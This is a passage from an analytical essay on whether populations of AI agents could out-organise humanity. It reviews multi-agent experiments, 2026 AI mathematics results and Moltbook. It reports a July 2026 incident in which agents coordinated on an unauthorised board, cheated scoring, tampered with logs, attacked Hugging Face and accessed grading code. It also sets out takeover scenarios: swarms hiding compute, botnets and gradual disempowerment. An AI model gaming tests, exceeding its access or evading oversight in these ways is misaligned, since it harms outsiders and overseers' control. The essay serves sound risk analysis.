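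So the value of human judgment to AIs depends on a gap that is widening. These tests leave out the value of human information, because everyone in them gets the same question and facts, whereas each firm in the copper market had its own knowledge. AIs might want people around for such knowledge long after they had stopped wanting human opinions, at least until they had their own sensors and workers in the same places.

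### Time, stakes and opponents

Most of these experiments are short. In the scaling study, a single agent took about seven turns per task and the busiest teams took about 44. Over months of work, an agent's records fill up with old and irrelevant material, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with single agents under those conditions. Short tests may therefore understate how well teams perform. They may also understate how far a group's habits drift, since ten generations of agents can pass in an afternoon and nobody has observed an AI society over several years.

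Agents in these tests also have little to lose. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* points out that an AI agent may have no stake in the outcome and face no accountability, while its human partner has to answer for it. Apart from the giving game, the tasks rarely set an agent's interest against its team's. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI population would keep cooperating once its members' interests conflicted.

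Almost none of the experiments include an adversary, and the few that do suggest that groups of agents are easy to manipulate. After a group in the naming game had settled on a word, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different one. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched. Fewer were needed to replace a word that the model was less inclined to adopt. In a simulated hiring process, *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* found that one biased agent passed its bias to the others, who kept it even after the experimenters removed the original agent. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured the pull of the majority in groups of 20 to 500 agents and found it at least as strong in the larger groups, so size does not protect a group either.

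People resisting an AI population could try to exploit this. So could a lone AI facing a civilization that has handed much of its work to agents. It would not have to outthink eight billion people if it could win over a minority of those agents.

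## What thousands of AI agents working together have done

The teams in these experiments had few members and small budgets. In September 2026, OpenAI assigned about 10,000 agents to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they solved it in 88 hours. Two months earlier, about 1,200 of the company's agents had begun cooperating without permission, and hundreds of them had helped break into another company's systems.

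### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a proof that a fluid at rest can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand as it speeds up. The terms for acceleration, pressure and friction all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

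People organised the work. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. They divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that blowup happens, and others that it is impossible. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled an easier question by proving that the Euler equations, which leave out friction, can blow up without any outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the solution had received some of these ideas.

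This arrangement resembles that of the partly connected groups that did best in Derex and Boyd's virus game, but the agents did not come up with it themselves.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, roughly three per agent per hour, and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI's account includes no run in which a single agent had the same budget, so it cannot show how much using many agents helped. Using many agents also helps most on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as proofs. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step.

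*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem stands because the computer checked the Lean version, but that check does not cover the argument that people can read.

### The dispute over credit

The idea of using the outside force came from people. Scientific American traces it to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Most experts had left the force out of the equations because they assumed it didn't affect whether a fluid could blow up. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up the idea about a year before OpenAI's announcement. He worked with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and with Anthropic's language models. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler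 equations can blow up under an outside force.

Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI accepts that the rumour concerned the pair and that they got the forced Euler result first. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before the pair released it, and points out that the proofs differ considerably. It also says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios says the dispute is about whether researchers can safely use the big laboratories' tools on unpublished discoveries.

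Even by OpenAI's account, the effort began with gossip among mathematicians. A rumour that a problem has been solved is useful because it suggests that a large effort to solve it will succeed. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which included decades of published work on fluids. This supports premise 1, but it offers little comfort, because the agents didn't have to give anything in return for the gossip or the published work.

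Buckmaster and Alpöge soon surpassed the crowd's result. On 20 November, they announced a blowup with no outside force, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They had a great deal of help from AI, but did not use 10,000 agents directed by a company.

### A solution to 3-SAT without human input

An October result from Anthropic is closer to the work of a lone AI. 3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether any set of answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* possible sets of answers, which for 100 variables is more than a million trillion trillion. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*. Computer scientists had assumed this for years and used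 it to argue that many other problems are hard.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens. The agents in OpenAI's crowd wrote about 13 million tokens each on average, and together they wrote more than 9,000 times as many as Claude. The two problems may differ greatly in difficulty, but Claude's result shows that a major discovery doesn't always require a crowd. Anthropic's researchers later worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and there is now also a Lean version of Claude's proof.

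Nobody guided the model, but it had learned from a great many people. The paper cites 92 works, from Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on the difficulty of proving theorems to research published in 2026. Several concern the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system with no obvious connection to lists of yes-or-no conditions. This breadth fits both Yudkowsky's picture of a single scientist who has read everything and the narrower form of premise 2, and the model did very well without colleagues.

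OpenAI's internal model independently reached a similar result, and its algorithm shows how little practical power a major discovery can bring. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables, which is more than any computer could store. The discovery removed the foundation of many theorems but made no real calculation faster.

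### One mathematician and Claude

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. It implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he found with Claude.

In Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and found the right setting for them. Claude then took over much of the invention. The mathematician Stepanov had settled a related question using polynomials that have the same zero many times over, and the proof adapts his method. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros, so Claude proposed imitating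 them with a long chain of "theta lifts", a known technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this proof, unlike other recent results from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. An attempt three months earlier also suggests this. Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and about 60 subagents (agents directed by another agent) tried some 650 ideas that failed. They improved a related bound but did not prove the hypothesis, and Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. The later success may be partly due to better models as well as to Alpöge, so comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much the human contributed.

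The proof also draws on a great deal of earlier work. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI result announced on 6 October. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), includes a census of the published results behind the proof. This is a good example of cumulative culture. But one mathematician and one AI model could draw on all of this work within a few months, which no mathematician working alone seems to have managed.

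### What Lean and its library contributed

A written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge did not publish it. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead. Two days later, Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Mathematicians could still accept it because of an artifact and an institution that people had already built.

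Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics in Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how contributors added the theory of these functions, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had therefore agreed on what a proof would have to establish before anyone had one. Without that agreement, a program could prove a subtly different and easier statement instead.

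The institution here is the community that maintains the Mathlib library. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, appeared the day after Alpöge's release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version that they had shortened with Claude to about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

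These tools weaken premise 3 in one respect. In mathematics, a solitary AI can use a proof checker to get the correction that Levy's scientists get from their rivals. This takes hours, and the AI does not have to persuade anyone to read its work. Society built the checker, but the AI can run it without society's cooperation.

Few other activities have anything comparable. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI. These views are compatible. If Yudkowsky is right about AI research, success in mathematics could lead to much more capable systems, but those systems would still have no comparable way to check whether a general will change sides or a population will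 accept a new government.

The mathematical results have not given any AI a position of its own either. Quanta Magazine reports that thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. OpenAI publishes its papers under the company's name. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, but this gives Claude no salary, vote or control over the computers it runs on.

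### Moltbook and the appearance of a society

OpenAI's agents had a problem to solve and staff to direct them, whereas Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, seemed to show what agents would do if left to themselves. Only AI agents could post, and people were supposed to watch. Within days, posts in which agents founded a religion or declared hostility to humanity drew worldwide attention.

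People were much more involved than this suggested. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered. Ning Li, in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting independently. Many agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone tends to post in a steady rhythm, and a person's prompts disrupt it. By this measure, about 15 per cent of active agents were autonomous and about 55 per cent showed signs of human influence. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts had produced about a third of all comments.

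Timing is an imperfect guide to whether an agent is acting independently. An independent agent would look irregular if its computer were sometimes switched off, and an agent with perfectly regular timing may still be playing a character that its owner wrote. Even so, the evidence is good enough to reject Moltbook as proof that agents spontaneously build a society.

### The July break-in

The best evidence that agents can organise themselves comes from an incident that OpenAI did not intend. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which worked on separate copies of a test and were meant to stay isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company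 that hosts AI models.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents taking part in the attack. The agents apparently wanted mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to get the answers, and the investigators found no plan to gain power. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join.

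The motive is less certain than the numbers, because 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were not genuine records. The controlled studies left open whether copies of a model could divide up work and build on one another's findings for days without a human organiser. The incident showed that they can, even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. They can also harm outsiders while pursuing a goal as trivial as a test score.

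The agents did not control anything they needed to keep running. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and nobody outside the company depended on them or had a reason to protect them. But OpenAI did not fully control them. It reported that on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. A population of agents that could hide such access for months would be far more dangerous, but these agents did not do so.

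People responded much more slowly than the agents had acted. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, who works at the safety laboratory Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and published their report on 26 August. OpenAI had the right to redact the report, but the investigators say they note every redaction that was important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that METR then called for independent investigations with much deeper access, to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

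The agents found their cheat in four hours, while the state took four months to reach a court, which illustrates Yudkowsky's point about speed. The state could tolerate the delay because the agents had gained nothing they could use to resist. If the agents had already been running essential services, investigators might not have had the summer to work out what had happened.

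## Scenarios in which the rival is a population of AIs

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were numerous but had no money, property or computers of their own. Several writers have asked what a much larger population of AIs could do if it acquired these resources. These writers accept premise 1 but expect AIs to form their own society, made up largely of copies.

### Bostrom on speed, numbers and quality

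Bostrom allowed for this in *Superintelligence*, where he distinguished three forms of superintelligence, summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at work that divides into parallel parts. It improves when it gains members or organises them better. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the other two, so a single fast mind might go on to build a collective.

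Premise 2, that being smarter adds only individual ability, fits speed and quality superintelligence. But a collective superintelligence is already a kind of society, so the argument against a lone AI does not apply to it.

To an AI thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, an hour's wait for an email would feel like four days. People competing with such AIs would have too little time to make decisions. In a thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the events of the last century happen ten times as fast, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

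Bostrom also asked whether one project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. He thought this depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, rivals a few months behind would be too late, but if it took decades, several projects would probably advance together. A large population of copies could speed up this transition by doing the research. Staff in large human organisations partly pursue their own interests, and Bostrom expected a population of copies to avoid this weakness because the parts of an AI system need not have interests of their own.

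### How many copies there could be

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put numbers on the idea in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that AIs with no more than human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He used a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who can afford the training can afford a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training a human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second:

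10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. These comparisons understate the labour, because copies do not sleep. Running without a break, they would work as many hours in a year as 1.3 billion full-time employees working about 2,000 hours each.

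The result is a ratio of two guesses, the compute used in training and the compute needed to run a human-level mind. If running such a mind takes ten times as many operations, which was Cotra's central estimate, the same training compute could run only 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central estimates for both numbers would give more copies than his own, because they also imply a larger training run.

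These guesses are now more than four years old, and they described an AI that might exist around 2036. Growth rates since then give a better idea of how soon such numbers could arrive. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. The combined gain is about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. A developer who could run 300,000 copies of a model today could then run 300 million in three years. If spending stopped growing, they would still expect at least a fourfold gain each year, and the same increase would take five years. At the fourfold rate, the budget for OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents would pay for about 640,000 of them three years later.

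These figures are for copies of the same model. Genewein and colleagues caution that people may use much of the gain for bigger models instead, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where each side needs the best model available. A struggle for control of the world would be such a contest, so extra copies of an old model might not help much.

More recently, in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a model could run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. One million instances at the lower speed would match 10 million people working without a break, and five million at the higher speed would match 500 million. Karnofsky's figure lies within that range. Agents already work at close to the lower speed. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents each wrote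 about 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, per second, which is about twelve times as fast as people talk.

Karnofsky compares the danger to that of a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, he described a future in which tens or hundreds of billions of human-level AIs do most of the world's thinking.

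Numbers alone do not bring power, though, and a defender of premise 1 should readily accept this. India had nearly 300 million people in 1900, and Britain ruled it with fewer than 200,000 Britons living there. The power of a population of AIs would depend on whether it could organise itself and accumulate knowledge better than people do.

### How a society of copies might improve

In *From AGI to ASI* (Google DeepMind, June 2026), Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. In about two hours, Karnofsky's 300 million copies could work as many hours as 30,000 experts do in ten years. But they could not do ten years of research that quickly, because many steps depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

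According to Genewein and colleagues, digital minds have six advantages over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve.

| Advantage | Example or effect |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | A language model can take in several books within seconds |
| Faster thinking | More computing power can speed up one line of reasoning or run several at once |
| Larger memory | Models already retain large parts of the internet |
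| Independence from any one machine | An AI can move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running |
| Exact copying | A copy includes everything the original has learned, and its owner can pause or restore it |
| Sharing of experience | Instances can learn from one another's records, and identical ones can pool what they learn directly |

The advantages of copying and sharing matter most to a population. A surgeon needs years to train one successor, but a developer could give one AI instance the equivalent of many lifetimes of practice in a speciality, start thousands of copies of it when there is work for them, and stop them afterwards.

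Genewein and colleagues also expect AIs to need fewer layers of bureaucracy. Human organisations need hierarchies because people communicate slowly, but an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. This weakens one reason for relying on coarse-grainings such as prices and statistics. It doesn't help with the pipe maker who discovers his limit only when he has to choose, because until then he has no answer to give.

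Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AIs could repeatedly improve themselves, by analogy with human evolution. In the *genetic* route, AIs write better code and design better chips for their successors. In the *cultural* route, they produce proofs, software and notes that later AIs can reuse and train on. AlphaZero improved at chess in this way, without a change to its design. In the *cooperative* route, AIs specialise, which frees resources for still more specialists. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, even with every relevant book at hand.

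This list suggests why premise 1 might hold for people but not for machines. Human genes change too slowly to have contributed much to recent progress, so most of it came from culture and cooperation. AIs can change their own design quickly, and they may be able to use all three routes at once.

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of near-identical copies gains anything from its size beyond extra labour. Human groups also benefit from the variety that comes with specialisation, but today's AI specialists are mostly one general model with different instructions, so their gains come largely from working in parallel. In the experiments with agents, too, teams did best when the work divided easily and somebody checked it.

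Extra labour might be enough for takeover. Copies that break into a thousand companies, or earn money from a thousand customers, do not need a different idea for each one. Variety would matter more in planning, where a mistake that all the copies share could ruin the attempt.

Lerchner, one of the co-authors, suggests a limit that adding more AIs might not remove. Current models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. For example, a model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity. Genewein and colleagues think that a large collective might still go far beyond human level, but if every copy lacks the ability to form new concepts, it is hard to see how more copies would supply it. Still, the proofs of 2026 show how much a model can achieve with existing concepts, and an AI population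 that wanted control would not need new physics to get it.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

The danger of an AI population became a public controversy in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called the July agents a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He argued that a more capable but no better aligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent *botnet* (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies slow the growth of AI capabilities and give outside evaluators lasting access to their work.

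His warning about what a swarm could do extrapolates from one incident. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that he gave few specifics and that the July agents had their safety filters turned off. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet has too many different networks for anyone to seize all of it. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, replied in effect that nobody would need to, because agents could do damage worldwide by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. In 2024, a faulty update from a single security company accidentally caused damage on that scale, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

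Others objected to the word "rogue". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the agents did what their training rewarded, inside a badly secured test (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). He may be right about the cause, but that offers little reassurance, since developers will probably make similar mistakes with more capable agents.

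The strongest objection concerns hardware. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Ortutay that the most capable models need huge data centres, and that very few computers in the world could host them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that a traditional botnet costs almost nothing to run on stolen devices, whereas a swarm of AIs needs a model and computing power. Companies can cut off access to commercial models, and anyone who uses a freely available model still has to pay for the computing. Lee called this a "leash" that defenders have never had on a botnet.

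Anthropic responded in October with experiments on much smaller models. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), these models could already do many of the tasks needed to spread on their own, but could not reliably complete the whole process. Anthropic thought they might manage it by the end of 2026. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but was not a prediction.

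The experiments answer only part of Thickstun's objection. Small models could run on many more machines, but they are less capable, so the models that spread most easily would not be the kind of AI that Amodei fears. The gap between small models and that kind of AI should narrow as the computing needed for a given ability falls.

Even a botnet on that scale would not be a takeover. Hundreds of billions of dollars is less than one per cent of annual world output, and people would go on governing themselves while they replaced the infected machines. The swarm could gain lasting control only if nobody could remove it.

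### Chips, electricity and defenders

Karnofsky thinks AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run computers without being shut down. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting it for them, make a deal with a government, or stay on a company's servers while appearing to do their jobs. He suggests a huge population could run in a fairly small space, perhaps underground.

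The last suggestion is hard to believe at present, given his own figures. An AI chip that performs 10^15 operations per second and draws about a kilowatt, roughly like current ones, could run ten of his copies. The full 300 million would need 30 million chips and 30 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Even one million copies would need 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts, and someone would have to supply the chips and bill for the power. At this scale, AIs could hide more easily among a company's legitimate work than in a bunker.

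This dependence protects people because they make the chips and run the power stations, but the protection weakens over time. If the computing that a copy needs falls fourfold each year, a million copies would fit on about 1,600 chips after three years, which is a small data centre. The protection also works only if people are willing to switch the machines off. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology, told Ortutay that an AI might rent computers from an outside provider that did not know what its customer was.

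Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects people to fight a hostile AI with comparably powerful AIs on their side. He also expects any AI strong enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it. This second hope has the same weakness as Levy's, because a system can understand why people value something without valuing it itself.

Defensive AIs are a better reason for confidence. If the hostile population is one among several, the rest of civilization can use other AIs to match its numbers and speed, and people own most of the hardware. But defence may be slower than attack. Ortutay points out that a company like Google can strengthen its systems quickly, while hospitals, schools and water plants may take years.

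Karnofsky replies that a balance of power does not help if the AIs on different sides would rather side with one another than with humans. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs relative to that of people. Defenders who use copies of the hostile model would be especially vulnerable, because those copies might share whatever made it hostile. Using models from different developers would reduce this risk, though similar training may give them similar faults.

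### Whether the copies would cooperate

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs will cooperate, without arguing for it. He asks readers to suppose that, for some reason, humans keep building AIs that join together to overthrow them, then works out whether the AIs would win. His arithmetic shows that the assumption matters a great deal, but does not measure how likely it is to be true.

The July incident is some evidence that copies do cooperate without instructions, although at least one agent refused to take part. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which the refusals went further. A group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents then denounced the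 cheating, tried to alert the conference's organisers and finally staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the dissenters could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters.

A conspiracy of a thousand people tends to fail because someone reveals it, and these agents behaved somewhat similarly. Giving every agent a reliable way to report the others may therefore be an easy defence. But the agents that objected were defending the rules of the conference, and agents might not object if the whole group saw nothing wrong with its plan. A group could also persuade its dissenters to go along, as the experiments on conformity suggest.

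Copies of an AI tend to make the same errors, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. But copies that share a mistaken goal can pursue it together without negotiating an agreement. A population of AIs with many different designs would be harder to fool, but it would have more trouble agreeing on what to do with the world.

### One system or many

Genewein and colleagues compare the AI with large groups of experts. The comparison gives the same result whether the AI has one instance or millions, so they don't have to decide whether a million copies are one system. They also discuss *group agents*, an idea from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A group agent, such as a company, can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. The July agents came close to being a group agent for a few days, although each had its own memory.

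Whether to count a population of AI copies as one AI or many depends on the purpose. Ten thousand copies do the work of ten thousand workers, but they tend to make the same mistakes, as a single worker would. A company can stop them all at once if they run only on its computers, but if they have spread to computers in fifty countries, stopping one leaves the others running.

The argument against takeover by a lone AI is weakened whether coordinated copies of an AI count as one system or as many. If they count as one, premise 3 is in doubt, because that system can divide its work and check its own results. If they count as many, premise 3 survives but covers only an AI that never makes copies, and whoever can train an AI can run many copies of it. Deliberately building few AIs would not remove the problem, because one escaped AI could copy itself onto other computers. Karnofsky, borrowing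 a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, describes a world full of such computers as "dry tinder everywhere".

Whether a population of AIs counts as one system or many makes no difference to how dangerous it is, but it could matter for the rules. A law that limited how much of a power grid one AI system may run would achieve little if every copy counted as a separate system. Some populations, such as millions of AIs that work for different owners and share no goal, would not count as one system on any view. Even without a plan, they could still leave people with little control if firms and states handed over their work one decision at a time.

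## Scenarios in which AI takes over the work of institutions

Defenders of premise 1 use it to argue that civilization would beat a lone AI. But if human power lies mainly in institutions, it may pass without a contest to whoever does the institutions' work. Firms and governments could give AI systems the work of setting prices, assessing claims and drafting laws because the systems do it faster and more cheaply than people.

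### Why institutions have had to serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask why economies, cultures and states give people at least some of what they want. One reason is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason, which they think may matter more, is that these systems have never been able to run without people. A coffee company, for example, has to pay its staff, and most people need their pay to buy coffee. In the United States, about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers for over a century.

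The state depends on people in a similar way. Soldiers, police officers and clerks can refuse orders, so even a dictator has to avoid angering too many of them. Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. That limited how harmful a belief could be and still survive.

AI could remove each of these dependencies. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government may fear falling behind other countries. People who expect a machine to replace them also have less reason to train, which makes replacing them more attractive. The institutions as a whole could stop serving people even if no AI sought power and every system did what its owner asked.

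Kulveit and colleagues give a small cultural example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little damage, but it survives partly because models reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people.

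The process could end in two ways. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but have less and less say over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose art and media are in some ways more vibrant than ever, though the cultures remain marginal within modern states. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford necessities. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice, because incomes and public services might be improving.

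### A state that no longer depends on wages

Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. AI then doubles the country's output, but most of the income goes to the owners of automated firms.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 360 |
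| Share of tax that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

The state could easily look after everyone. Its revenue rises from $260 billion to $420 billion, and if it also raised the tax on profits to about 27 per cent, it could replace all the take-home pay workers had lost.

But the government now has much less reason to care what workers can do. Before AI, schools that raised wages by 10 per cent would have brought in another $18 billion a year in tax, while an equal rise in profits would have brought in $8 billion. Now the same rise in wages brings in $6 billion, and the same rise in profits brings in $36 billion. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would switch from building schools to building power stations for data centres. Strikes also put less pressure on the government. A month-long general strike would once have stopped most production and most of the month's tax. If the automated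 firms keep running, it now costs the state $5 billion out of $35 billion.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they tend to be less accountable to everyone else. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still run their own ministries, courts and army, and most of them still pay tax on their wages. Norway therefore suggests that a change in revenue alone need not end democracy, but it is weaker evidence about a state that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work.

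Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the obvious remedies can make matters worse. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains leverage over them when they have already lost their leverage over it. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Firms that profit from AI can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep the rules loose. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, although they suggest measures such as taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests.

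*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that institutions today serve people well enough to notice and correct their mistakes. If public debate has already deteriorated too far for that, the remedies may fail even before AI replaces many people. It would also be hard to tell how much of any later decline AI had caused.

### Christiano's proxies and Critch's production web

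*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a similar loss of control. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country is harder, because there is no quick way to test whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects AI trained by trial and error to be much better at the first kind of task. Police forces would then lower the number of reported crimes, and eventually the easiest way to do this would be to discourage people from reporting them.

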